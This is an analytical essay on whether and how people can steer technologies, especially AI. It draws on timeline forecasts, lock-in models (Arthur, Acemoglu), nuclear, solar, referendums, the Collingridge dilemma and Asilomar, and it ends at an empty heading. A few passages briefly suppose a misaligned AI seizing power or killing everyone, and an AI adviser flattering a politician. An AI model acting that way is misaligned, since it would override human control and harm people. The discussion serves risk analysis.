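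Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will benefit. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could promise now that whichever of them builds superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the gains. A country would probably prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of an enormous fortune to a 20 per cent chance of all of it, because 20 per cent would already buy most of what it wants. Once one country has won, it no longer has a reason to agree. The promise would be hard to make binding, since the winner would have both the motive and the power to break it.

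People can also influence when AI starts to help. Suppose a new weapon will appear in 12 months, and AI capable of designing a defence will appear in 14. If researchers bring that AI forward by three months by collecting the right training data, it will arrive before the weapon. This small gain in speed counts as steering because it changes which comes first. Officials must also be able to use the AI. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, American and British civil servants doing sensitive work couldn't easily use the best publicly available models in 2025.

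The quality of the help matters too. An AI adviser could flatter a politician and suggest ways to stay in power, or it could challenge her and refuse to help with abuses. Companies are already writing rules for how their models should behave, and those rules may carry over to later models. Finally, if only a few company leaders or officials have access to the best advice, everyone else will find it harder to hold them to account.

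MacAskill and Moorhouse would put off most preparation for nanotechnology and for technologies that reshape people's preferences, but they would still want a few people to learn about these technologies.

These exceptions mostly justify preparing for AI, including in fields such as space law that have little to do with programming. Some other causes, such as handing out bed nets, fit none of the exceptions and need a different justification.

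### Forecasts of AI and the speed at which it spreads

On 10 November 2026, two groups published very different views of what to expect. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

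Lifland and colleagues' main evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR guessed that AI had caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of that much acceleration by November below 4 per cent. METR would not have been surprised if overall progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast as in the past, so further measurements could change the forecast again.

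According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026*, forecasters tended to move their predicted dates for AGI earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025 and earlier again in early 2026.

A larger panel gave much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts for AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all their useful tasks, in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the median expert gives a 25 per cent chance that it happens by 2039 and a 50 per cent chance by 2050. Multiplying these chances by 80 per cent gives overall chances of roughly 20 per cent by 2039 and 40 per cent by 2050.

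The panel answered in April and May 2026, before the mathematical breakthroughs of the autumn. Its members also expected that by the end of the year AI would manage software tasks of about three and a half hours with 80 per cent reliability. A model had already passed three hours by 8 May. This is a reason to expect earlier dates than the panel did, though doing well on software tasks is much easier than beating professionals in every office job.

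The panel is less cautious about DOMINANCE. On average, the experts gave a 35 per cent chance that by 2040 AI will have had at least as much impact as agriculture, including an 11 per cent chance that its impact will be comparable to the rise of humans.

The other publication of 10 November came from people who expect society to change more slowly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor first set out their position in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they don't mean that AI is unimportant. They argue that laboratories can invent things much faster than people and organisations can put them to use. In a set of slides with the same title, Narayanan expected the transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

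*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), the latest statement of their view, again argues that human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI has its effects. AI may find new drugs quickly, but clinical trials still take years. They think the discussion should go on to whether trials could be faster, perhaps by replacing some of them with computer simulations. The chemist might do more good by working on that than by finding another molecule.

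They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. In their own tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced, which suggests that AI can't yet do open-ended research. Four months earlier, in the talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds "unless and until" something like self-improving AI breaks the pattern. Lifland and colleagues think this is about to happen.

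Both groups could be partly right. AI might take over research inside one company in 2027 while hospitals, courts and farms change slowly. The optimist's argument that AI will make other work pointless would then fail for many years, because AI can't solve malaria until people use what it invents. The pessimist's argument is much less affected, because neither a misaligned AI able to seize power nor terrorists using AI to design a virus would have to wait for hospitals to adopt AI.

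To show how much the timing matters, we assume that AI completely takes over a project's job after either three or thirty years, with equal probability. The table shows how much of the project's benefit would still come from today's work.

| When the project pays off | AI takes over after 3 years | AI takes over after 30 years | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over 3 years | 100% | 100% | 100% |
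| Evenly over 10 years | 30% | 100% | 65% |
| Evenly over 60 years | 5% | 50% | about 28% |
| All at once in year 10 | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Projects with quick benefits do well whether the technology arrives soon or late, but the case for projects with later benefits depends heavily on the forecast of when it will arrive. Someone who plans health services for a poor country may be wasting her time if AI changes everything next year, but could achieve a great deal if that change takes twenty years.

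Slow diffusion would also give people longer to negotiate treaties and train officials, so missing this year's opportunity would matter less. Help from AI would come later, which is a reason to leave fewer problems to it. Preparations that need several years would become more practical. By contrast, in the short-timeline scenario in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, powerful AI arrives before countries make any binding agreements about it, and AI safety funders probably can't spend most of their money effectively in time. AI could still outweigh other causes if its effects took decades, but there would be less reason for everyone to abandon other work this year.

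### Bed nets

Even a forecast of superhuman AI researchers in 2027 is little reason to stop buying insecticide-treated bed nets. A net lasts about three years, so AI could make it pointless only by removing the need for it within that time. If an AI-designed treatment ended malaria two years after a family received a net, the net would still have provided at least two-thirds of its protection. Health workers would probably need longer than that to test such a treatment and deliver it to remote villages.

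A good outcome from AI could make bed nets more valuable. If AI leads to medicine that greatly extends healthy life, a child who survives until then gains more years than today's life expectancy suggests. Longtermists may still decide that work on AI matters more than bed nets, as many had already decided about work on existential risks in general. Slow diffusion of AI hardly affects the case for nets, but it strengthens the case for malaria projects that take longer, such as training doctors or developing a vaccine.

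### Factory farming

AI might design cultured meat so cheap that farms can't compete. Clatterbuck and her colleagues first argued that building factories to make it would take years. A commenter replied that AI could design better factories, that investors made rich by AI could pay for them, and that companies could build many at once, perhaps within a couple of years. Clatterbuck conceded the point and now thinks the main obstacle is whether people will accept the new meat and laws will allow it, although she wonders what would happen if it became far cheaper before people wanted it.

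AI may well overtake the work of a scientist who is slowly improving a recipe for cultured meat. A campaign that gets hens out of cages next year is much less likely to be wasted, because the hens benefit almost immediately. AI could also make factory farms more profitable and much larger. If it did so through a new automated monitoring system, banning that system might prevent a huge amount of suffering, and the law would be easier to pass before companies had invested in the equipment. If AI takes decades to spread, the scientist's work regains much of its value and the law becomes less urgent.

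### Engineered pandemics

Lack of knowledge has made it hard for terrorists to create biological weapons. As AI removes that obstacle, controls on the materials become more important. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters and found that recent AI capabilities could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times as likely. AI had already crossed one critical threshold in early 2025, though most of the experts had not expected this until 2030.

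If a control on materials prevents a fixed share of such epidemics, it also becomes two to five times as valuable. AI will probably make some other work in the field less valuable, such as designing vaccines by hand. But somebody still has to build the vaccine factories, stockpile masks and monitor sewage for new viruses. These preparations take time, and an epidemic may arrive before AI can solve the problem.

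Slow diffusion makes the problem worse, because an attacker needs only one capable model and a laboratory, while the defence depends on thousands of hospitals and public agencies changing how they work. Kapoor and colleagues want resilience to be central to managing AI risks, so people who expect slow change and people who expect a sudden transformation can support the same resilience projects.

### Nuclear risk

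AI is unlikely to solve the problem of nuclear weapons by itself, because the obstacle is mistrust between governments, and each will have its own AI. Ord estimates that AI poses a hundred times as much existential risk as nuclear war, so a longtermist without special expertise would usually choose to work on AI. But AI could make nuclear war more likely, and a commenter on the work of Clatterbuck and her colleagues thought that funding for work on existential risks other than AI had already fallen dramatically. The commenter proposed maintaining funding for work on nuclear and pandemic risks, and taking the extra money for AI from projects on poverty, animals and climate that would take a long time to produce results.

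The slower AI progresses, the more ordinary nuclear risk there is to reduce. If Ord's 1 in 1,000 is spread evenly over the century, the risk is about 1 in 50,000 over the next two years and 1 in 2,000 over the next fifty. But very fast progress could make each year more dangerous, because leaders would have less time to think.

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the Cuban missile crisis happening ten times as fast, so that it lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, believed that with only 24 hours to decide, they would have chosen a much riskier course. A hotline between two governments, or an agreed procedure for checking for false alarms, could help in such a crisis, but only if the governments had set it up beforehand.

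## Whether a technology's direction can be changed, and for how long

The argument for steering a technology assumes that its direction is still open (contingency) and will last once set (persistence). Similarly, a hotline between governments does good only if they wouldn't have set it up anyway and it still works when the crisis comes.

### Whether everything possible gets built

Technological determinists think that nature and existing knowledge largely fix the path technology takes, and that society adapts to whatever arrives. Many cases of people inventing the same thing at about the same time support this view. Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, a careful version of the idea, holds that unless people effectively stop developing science and technology, they will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.

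The conjecture leaves more room for choice than it seems to, because it is about broad capabilities, such as fast travel by road, which people can gain without ever building a good steam car. It also doesn't specify when capabilities will arrive, in what order, or who will control them.

The order in which technologies arrive can matter a great deal even if people eventually build all of them. Suppose a new weapon carries a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year until there is a defence against it. If the defence arrives twenty years after the weapon, the chance of catastrophe is about 18 per cent (1 − 0.99²⁰). Bringing the defence forward by five years lowers the chance to about 14 per cent. If the defence comes first, the danger never arises. A world that survives ends up with the same two technologies in every case, so the conjecture could be true and the order would still affect the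 chance of survival.

A determinist can reply that competition also determines the order in which technologies are developed, because anyone who holds back loses to someone who doesn't. That may be true of some technologies, but it depends on people's incentives, which laws and subsidies can change.

### How a few early buyers can decide the winner

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist Brian Arthur showed how chance can select between designs that both work. He imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Each side becomes more attractive as more people use it, so everybody ends up on the same side. Nobody can tell beforehand which side it will be, and something as small as a dog running into the road at the right moment might decide it.

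Arthur calls this increasing returns, meaning that a technology becomes more worth adopting as more people adopt it. Engineers learn from experience and improve the design, and users gain from having the same standard as their neighbours. An encyclopedia entry on *path dependence* gives the example of track gauge. A gauge is more valuable to a railway when more of its connecting lines use it.

In the formal model, buyers arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B. Half of them, the R-buyers, naturally prefer A, and the other half, the S-buyers, prefer B. They arrive in random order, and each takes whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment and keeps it. The values are:

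| | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| R-buyer | a_R + r × n_A | b_R + r × n_B |
| S-buyer | a_S + s × n_A | b_S + s × n_B |

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of people who have already chosen each technology. The a and b terms are the value each technology would have if nobody else used it, and r and s are how much each earlier buyer adds to that value.

Suppose each buyer values their favourite technology at 10 and the other at 7.5, and each earlier buyer of a technology adds 1 to its value. Here is one possible sequence of purchases.

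| Buyer | Type | Value of A | Value of B | Choice | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | 10 | 7.5 | A | 1 |
| 2 | S | 8.5 | 10 | B | 0 |
| 3 | R | 11 | 8.5 | A | 1 |
| 4 | R | 12 | 8.5 | A | 2 |
| 5 | R | 13 | 8.5 | A | 3 |
| 6 | S | 11.5 | 11 | A | 4 |

The sixth buyer prefers B but takes A, because four people already use A and only one uses B. Everyone who comes later also takes A. If the next four buyers are three S, who prefer B, and one R, who prefers A, then A has nine of the ten buyers, although half of them preferred B. If the same ten people had arrived in the order S, R, S, S, S, R, R, R, R, S, then B would have had nine.

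With these numbers, whichever technology first gets three buyers ahead wins for good. Until then, each buyer is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* works out the odds by comparing this process to a gambler betting on coin tosses until he reaches his target or goes broke. A's chance of winning is its lead plus three, divided by six, so it is a half at the start, two-thirds when A is one ahead, and five-sixths when A is two ahead. The first buyer therefore changes A's chance by 17 percentage points, while the hundredth almost certainly has no effect because one technology has already won.

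Luck matters less when people care more strongly about the technologies themselves. If 60 per cent of buyers prefer A, B still wins about 23 per cent of the time. But if one technology had to be ten buyers ahead before people gave up their favourite, B would win less than 2 per cent of the time, and a determinist who predicted A would nearly always be right.

The winner may also be the worse technology. Suppose all buyers are alike, A is worth 10 at first and gains 1 with each buyer, and B is worth 8 at first but gains 3. The first buyer takes A, and so does everyone else. After twenty buyers A is worth 30, but B would be worth 68 if they had all chosen it. A subsidy of just over 2 to the first buyer would have been enough to make everyone choose B. Once twenty people have bought A, a government would have to pay the next eight to choose B, at a total cost of about 92, before B became attractive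 on its own.

This is why Arthur thought that small subsidies do nothing once a market has locked in. Large ones can drive out the technology that was winning, so a government would struggle to keep both road and rail freight healthy with subsidies. In the published version of the model, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), Arthur added that people's expectations can make lock-in worse, presumably because a buyer who expects a technology to win has one more reason to choose it.

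Some technologies instead become less attractive as more people adopt them. Hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as the best dam sites are used up, so later buyers choose something else. In Arthur's model, diminishing returns like these lead to an even split of the market, whatever order people arrive in. The benefits of adoption can also run out, which may let two technologies share the market.

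Arthur thought this improved the old argument about historical accidents. Friedrich Engels had claimed that without Napoleon "another would have filled his place", while other writers saw history as a series of accidents. On Arthur's account, Engels would be right about dams but wrong about keyboards. Arthur's own example of an accident is the petrol car, which gained its decisive lead between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs happened to be better than existing steam cars and large manufacturers switched to them. A NASA study in 1970 concluded that a steam engine for cars could weigh about the same as an ordinary one and cost no more in fuel. This is at best weak evidence that the wrong technology won. Nobody spent seventy years improving steam cars, so we can't compare them fairly with petrol cars, and nearly every claim of this kind has the same problem.

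### When temporary support is enough

In Arthur's model, buyers affect which technology improves, but nobody decides what to research. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) adds that choice. In its model, an economy makes goods from a clean input and a dirty one, such as renewable and fossil energy, and scientists work on whichever they expect to be more profitable.

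Three forces affect whether scientists work on clean or dirty technology. Research builds on earlier research, so it achieves more in the technology that is already ahead. A larger market also attracts scientists. Prices, however, draw them towards the less advanced technology, because its input is scarcer and sells for more. Whether the first two forces outweigh the third depends on the elasticity of substitution, ε, which measures how easily people can replace one input with the other. If ε is 3, a 1 per cent fall in the relative price of clean energy raises its use relative to dirty energy by 3 per cent.

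If both kinds of research are equally likely to succeed, and we leave out a small correction, then:

profit from clean research ÷ profit from dirty research = (A_c / A_d)^((1 − α)(ε − 1))

A_c and A_d measure how advanced the clean and dirty technologies are, and α is the share of income spent on machines, which Acemoglu and colleagues set at one-third. When ε is 3, the exponent is 4/3. If the clean technology is then half as advanced as the dirty one, clean research earns about 40 per cent as much as dirty research, so every scientist works on the dirty technology and the gap widens.

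A government can draw scientists into clean research with a subsidy that multiplies their profits from it by about 2.5. If the clean technology then improves by 2 per cent a year while the dirty one stays the same, it catches up after 35 years, and from then on scientists choose clean research without a subsidy. If the government waits ten years, the dirty technology moves further ahead and catching up takes 45 years.

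Temporary support prevents disaster only if the environment starts in good enough condition and the clean and dirty inputs are close enough substitutes (here, ε of at least 1.5). If ε is 1.2, dirty energy use still grows by about 0.4 per cent a year even if all research moves to clean energy, because a richer economy uses more of both. Regulation must then be permanent. If ε is below 1, people need the two inputs together, and the only way to avoid disaster is to stop economic growth.

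Acemoglu and colleagues thought that clean and dirty energy were probably close substitutes, at least once people could store and transport renewable energy efficiently. When they ran the model with ε at 10, the best policy moved 90 per cent of production to clean inputs within 30 years. With ε at 3, the same shift took more than a century, even when the government cared nearly as much about future people as present ones and immediately redirected all research. In one run with ε at 10, delaying the policy by ten years did as much harm as permanently reducing everyone's consumption by 8.5 per cent.

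The model also bears on the determinist's point about competition. In an earlier version, Acemoglu and colleagues divided the world into two countries and found that regulation in the richer North alone might avoid a global disaster, provided the inputs were close enough substitutes. One plausible reason is that others will copy a clean technology once it is good enough, whether or not they care about the environment.

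These results depend on two simplifications in the basic model. It assumes that better fossil-fuel technology does not improve renewable energy technology, and it ignores that oil can run out. When Acemoglu and colleagues included the limit on oil, rising oil prices sometimes moved research to clean energy without government help. In that case CONTINGENCY fails, because research would have taken the better direction anyway.

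### Nuclear reactors

Most nuclear reactors use ordinary water, which engineers call light water, to cool the core and slow the neutrons. Some experts considered other designs better for producing electricity. But the US Navy had chosen light-water reactors for its submarines and developed them heavily, so they had a large head start when a civilian market appeared. By the time other designs were ready, light-water reactors were entrenched.

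According to the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026), most nuclear reactors in use are still pressurised water reactors, a light-water type that became predominant in the 1970s, and their number is growing. The next most common types, boiling water reactors, which also use light water, and a heavy-water design, have both declined in number in recent years.

The choice has lasted partly because countries that build the same design repeatedly seem to get faster at it. China finished a reactor in 2025 after 62 months, while one that India finished that year had taken 163, though the two countries differ in many other ways. Another reason is that reactors last for decades. Those that closed in 2025 were almost 49 years old on average, and 46 of the reactors still able to operate started up more than fifty years ago.

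The US Navy's choice of light-water reactors around 1950 has affected the nuclear industry for three-quarters of a century. This is good evidence that a technology's direction can persist, but weaker evidence that steering it was worth much. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity has fallen from about 17 per cent in the mid-1990s to 9 per cent. A better reactor might have stopped this decline, or people might have rejected nuclear power anyway, for the same reasons. Light-water reactors might also have become dominant without the Navy.

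### Solar panels

Solar power is closer to the case Acemoglu and colleagues had in mind. In 2000 Germany began to guarantee owners of solar panels a high price for their electricity for twenty years. The policy was very expensive for the emissions it prevented at the time. Panels cost a lot, Germany isn't sunny, and after eight years the panels still produced less than 1 per cent of the country's electricity.

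German subsidies for solar panels created a market, and manufacturers built larger factories to supply it. The price of panels has fallen by more than 99 per cent since the mid-1970s, and in many places people now install them because they are cheap. If the subsidies caused much of this, they have reduced emissions far more than the subsidized panels alone did.

It is hard to tell how much of the fall in solar panel prices the subsidies caused. The usual evidence is that the price has fallen by roughly a fifth each time the total number of panels ever installed has doubled. If that total grows by 35 per cent a year, it doubles about every 2.3 years, and prices fall by about 9 per cent a year. The subsidies could have caused this by giving manufacturers more practice. But the figures would look the same if prices had fallen at that rate for some other reason, such as laboratory research or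 cheaper silicon, and people had bought more panels because they were cheaper.

The truth is probably a mixture, and even sceptics can accept that subsidies made cheap solar power arrive sooner. That would matter more than speeding up most other technologies, because a coal plant can run for forty years. If a country gets cheap solar panels before it builds its power stations rather than after, the difference could last for decades.

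### Technologies that people have decided not to build

Restraint in developing a technology is harder to study than support for it, because when nobody builds something, it is often unclear whether people held back or just didn't want it. The clearest cases of restraint are those where others have shown that the technology is possible.

Germany has closed all its nuclear reactors. Seven reactors shut down worldwide in 2025, and four of them, including three in Belgium, closed because of political decisions rather than age. So governments can give up a working, profitable technology. But national restraint has affected where reactors are located much more than whether they exist. In the same year, work began on eleven new reactors, nine in China and two in Russia, and the world's nuclear plants produced more electricity than ever before.

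Human cloning is a better example of restraint that has worked everywhere. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and have since cloned monkeys, but nobody is known to have produced a cloned child, and many countries forbid doing so. Biologists who oppose creating mirror life (organisms made from mirror-image molecules) hope for similar restraint.

The demand for cloned children is small, however, and no country needs them to win a war. The case shows that people can leave a possible technology unbuilt for thirty years, but it is much weaker evidence about a technology that would make its owner rich or powerful. Neither case refutes the completion conjecture, since a technology delayed for thirty years could still arrive eventually. If the danger is temporary, though, a thirty-year delay may be enough.

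### How long narrow decisions last

People often steer technology through laws, so the value of steering depends on how long those laws last and whether they would have passed anyway. Close referendums help answer both questions. A policy that wins 51 per cent of the vote is usually much like one that wins 49 per cent, so later differences between them are probably due to the result itself.

Records cover more than 800 policies that American states put to a close vote after 1900. A century later, just under 80 per cent of those that barely passed were in force. Just under 40 per cent of those that barely failed were also in force, because supporters had tried again and won. Passing the first time therefore raised a policy's chance of being in force a century later by about 40 percentage points. Most of the failed policies that later passed did so within the first few decades.

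Charities have often assumed that winning a campaign brings a policy forward by about five years. On this evidence, a typical win adds more than ten times that, and one estimate is a hundred extra years or more. I put less weight on the hundred, because probably only about half of those years fall within the period the data cover, and the rest are extrapolated. But the chemist's licensing rule still looks considerably better on this evidence, since it was worth five times as much if it lasted fifty years instead of ten.

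Policies most likely persist because people stop paying attention to them. Voters don't seem to change their minds about a policy once they have lived with it, and important policies last about as long as minor ones. Policies that drew a lot of news coverage before the vote, or that directly affected many people, were less persistent.

This makes the result harder to extend to AI, which gets a great deal of attention. The result also calls for caution because a weaker version of a failed tax or a failed bill in Congress often passes later, so the difference between winning and losing is smaller than it looks. American towns that narrowly rejected proposals to conserve land often approved them in a later vote. A law can also stay in force long after it has stopped mattering. For example, a rule about who may download a drug-design model could remain in force for a century but be useless after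 five years because people no longer use such models to design drugs.

### What this means for AI

AI has most of the features that produce increasing returns in Arthur's model. Klinger and colleagues point out that researchers came up with many of the key ideas behind deep learning, the training of large neural networks, between the 1950s and the 1980s. The ideas became practical in the 2010s, partly because companies had developed powerful graphics chips for video games. Success then attracted investment, which paid for more data and computers suited to the same approach. If gamers had wanted a different kind of chip, another approach might have succeeded first.

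Researchers analysed the topics of AI papers posted online to find out whether the field was narrowing, and found that the variety of topics had stopped growing. Papers with authors from private companies covered a narrower range of topics than those from universities and had more influence on later work. Companies concentrated on methods that need large amounts of data and computing power, and did less work on other methods, the ethics of AI and uses in health.

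This was in January 2022, before chatbots became popular. Later events suggest that the leading companies remain close together. OpenAI and a team that included an Anthropic mathematician each solved the Navier–Stokes problem in the autumn of 2026, less than three months apart. If one company gave up a capability, another would probably have it within months, so the arrival of capabilities looks fairly deterministic. Companies can still differ in what their models refuse to do, who can use them and how well anyone can check them.

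Narrowing can help someone who wants to steer. If everyone uses the same design, a safety method that works for it works everywhere, just as inspectors can learn more from a hundred similar reactors than from a hundred different ones. But any flaw in the design will also be everywhere, and researchers may have no alternative ready. Klinger and colleagues also worry that the dominant approach suits some fields badly. Advertising has plenty of data, but education has less, and doctors may need systems whose reasoning they can follow.

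The model of clean and dirty research also raises the question of how easily safer AI can replace riskier AI. If a design whose reasoning people can inspect would do the same work for the same price once researchers had caught up, a government could fund it for ten years and then stop, and companies would keep using it. If the safer design will always be slower or less capable, companies will be tempted to abandon it, and the funding or regulation can never end. People who work on AI safety disagree about which case is closer to the truth, and the answer may well differ between safety measures.

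AI also differs from nuclear power in that a reactor runs for decades, while a leading model may be out of date in a year. Any single model is therefore unlikely to cause lock-in. The chips, data centres, skills and habits that have grown up around the models will probably last longer, and so will the laws. Governments can change these most easily before companies have invested heavily in them, just as Arthur's early subsidy was much cheaper than the later one. That time has passed for large neural networks, but may not have for the legal status of AI systems, for example.

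### Whether everything washes out

The most serious objection to PERSISTENCE is that nearly everything people do now will eventually stop making a difference. Empires fall, later generations rewrite constitutions, and even a law that lasts a century covers very little of a million-year future. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this view persistence scepticism. In its strongest form, only the extinction of civilisation has permanent effects, so longtermists should try to prevent extinction rather than improve the future in other ways.

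If AI killed everyone and then built a civilisation of its own, a civilisation that began with humans would still exist. Oddly, a consistent persistence sceptic would therefore have no special reason to work on AI alignment, which many longtermists consider the top priority. Most people who say that effects wash out presumably think the difference between a human future and a machine one would last, so they already accept that something other than extinction can have lasting effects.

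*Beyond Existential Risk* gives two ways other things could last. The first is AI that enforces a constitution. Human institutions change partly because people die and their successors want something else. An AI system could make exact copies of itself, store them in many places and compare itself with the originals to check that its goals hadn't changed. The second is space settlement. Star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack, because they are far apart and defenders could put up clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attackers wanted. Whoever settled a system first might then keep it, and their values and form of government, for good.

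Both are speculative, since nobody has built such an AI and no war has been fought over a star. But the reply to the sceptic holds even if they are unlikely. Suppose a policy's effect halves every fifty years. Over all of time, it adds up to about 72 years of the full effect. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the policy becomes permanent instead, in a future of a million years, that chance adds an expected 100 years of the full effect, which is more than the 72 years from the fading effect.

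This calculation is easy to abuse, because a tiny chance of permanence can make almost any policy look important. It helps to ask how the policy would become permanent. Most policies are unconnected to AI constitutions or the division of space, and for them the chance could be far below 1 in 10,000. Earlier events can matter if they affect who is in charge when lock-in happens. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a hypothetical dictator who is secure for only ten years, uses that time to find a way to stay for another twenty, and then acquires AI that can keep him in power forever.

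How much of an effect lasts also depends on when lock-in comes. If an effect halves every fifty years, about 76 per cent of it remains after twenty years, but only 6 per cent after two hundred. People who expect powerful AI soon therefore have more reason to think that present choices will last, while people who expect it in a few centuries should mostly agree with the sceptic.

Permanence is bad if people have chosen badly, so *Beyond Existential Risk* also recommends delaying lock-in. Among other things, it proposes clauses in major treaties that make countries decide periodically whether to renew them. The referendum evidence gives this idea some support. If old laws survive mainly because nobody is thinking about them, a compulsory vote every twenty years would make people reconsider them, though good laws would sometimes be lost.

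## Telling the better direction from the worse

FORESIGHT is the premise that people can tell which direction for a technology is better and what promotes it. A compulsory vote on an old law requires similar judgment, because it helps only if voters can tell by then whether the law has done more good than harm. People trying to steer a new technology have far less experience to go on. If the other premises hold and FORESIGHT fails, steering can do lasting damage.

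### The dilemma of control

Collingridge (1980) argued in *The social control of technology* that people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know about them and are able to change the technology. Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* quotes his summary of the early stage: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." By the time people know the effects, companies have invested in the technology, customers rely on it, and any change is slow and expensive.

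Taken literally, the dilemma would make it impossible to control any technology well. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, compared it with several decades of experience and found that it is real but often milder than it sounds. New products frequently do harm in familiar ways. For example, an engineer who has never seen a particular engine can still predict roughly what will come out of its exhaust. Governments let millions of dirty cars onto the roads before they acted, but they did then make cars cleaner.

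Collingridge thought nuclear power showed the dilemma at its worst, but Parson counts it as a success, apart from the unsolved problems of waste and weapons. Nobody could predict every way a reactor might fail, but there were few reactors, competent organisations ran most of them, and everyone dreaded an accident. Engineers therefore added several layers of protection without knowing exactly which ones they would need.

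Harm has been hardest to predict when nobody knew how it would come about. Manufacturers had sold chlorofluorocarbons for decades as safe for refrigerators and spray cans before two chemists worked out in the 1970s that the chemicals could destroy the ozone layer. Harm is also hard to predict when it depends on how people use a product, as with smartphones, or when one name covers many different activities. Parson puts AI and synthetic biology in this last group, so foresight is weakest for some of the technologies that longtermists most want to steer.

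Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, argues that a technology's dangers are easier to anticipate when they follow from its defining feature. Nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, so physicists could foresee a terrible bomb long before anyone built one. Similarly, a model that predicts how molecules affect the body will probably be able to find poisons.

Other dangers are much harder to see. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that don't reflect radar. His superiors told him the work had no significant military value, and the censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it to develop a stealth bomber. If Cold War military censors could miss this danger, a charity that assesses research proposals will miss some too.

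### Making mistakes cheaper to correct

Collingridge wanted people to choose technologies that they could correct after finding out they were wrong, rather than rely on better prediction. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) describes several ways to do this. A country can keep several designs in use so that it doesn't depend on any one. It can also build many small units instead of a few huge ones, make decisions in small steps, and keep monitoring a technology after it is well established. Collingridge also favoured options with a low "control cost", meaning the cost of correcting a mistaken decision.

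Suppose a government can build one large power station or many small ones. If it has chosen the right technology, the large station is worth 120 and the small ones 100, because of economies of scale. If it has chosen the wrong technology, it loses 100 on the large station but only 10 on the small ones, since it can stop after the first few. With a 10 per cent chance of error, the large station has the higher expected value, 98 against 89. With a 30 per cent chance, the small ones do, 67 against 54. Once the chance of error passes about 18 per cent, the government should build small stations, even if it still thinks it has probably chosen the right technology.

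The chemist could apply this to her drug-design model. If the company lets anyone download the model, nobody can take it back. The company could instead let a few laboratories use it on the company's own computers, watch what they do, and then widen access, with the option to stop at any point. The delay would prevent some useful research, but the company wouldn't have to predict every misuse.

Monitoring can also mislead. In the 1930s one scientist, Robert Kehoe, was the leading authority on lead in the environment, and his findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. A forecast can look right because planners acted on it. If they expect people to use more electricity, they build more power stations, and consumers adjust to the extra supply. Collingridge wanted people with different interests to scrutinise technologies, but as Genus and Stirling point out, he didn't explain how to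 identify everyone a technology would affect or how to give them real influence.

Competition makes it harder to go slowly, because a company that waits for evidence may lose customers to one that doesn't. Learning from mistakes also requires surviving them. A city can try out a new bus and withdraw it if the brakes fail, but nobody can test how dangerous a pandemic virus is by releasing it in stages.

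### What happened at Asilomar

The best-known attempt to steer a technology early took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Biologists had recently learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Some feared that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and spread cancer, or that the work would create bacteria that antibiotics couldn't kill. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg had asked colleagues worldwide to pause the experiments that most worried the group.

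About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar to decide what to do next. They agreed that most of the research could go ahead, with precautions matched to the estimated danger of each experiment. These included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them. A few kinds of experiment, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, would have to wait. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed rules in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years.

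The feared epidemic never came. Parson thinks control was relatively easy because the danger came from research, which governments fund and can stop funding, and because the researchers were a small, well-connected group. He accepts, though, that the scientists may either have assessed the risk responsibly or have known too little to assess it, gambled and been lucky.

A single good outcome doesn't show that the work was safe, because even a 10 per cent chance of disaster would have left a 90 per cent chance that nothing happened. But laboratories all over the world have done this kind of work routinely for about fifty years, which is strong evidence that most of it was never very dangerous. The scientists who called for a pause had overestimated the risk. Their mistake did little harm, because they had chosen measures that others could relax as evidence came in. Some researchers lost a few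 months of work and faced stricter rules for a few years.

Historians disagree about whether Asilomar was a model of responsibility or a way for scientists to keep outsiders from regulating them. The organisers limited the discussion to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the genetic modification of people. The Soviet Union later secretly used genetic engineering in its weapons programme. The participants therefore took good precautions against accidents but did nothing about deliberate misuse, which was probably the greater danger.

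### Changing the order of arrival

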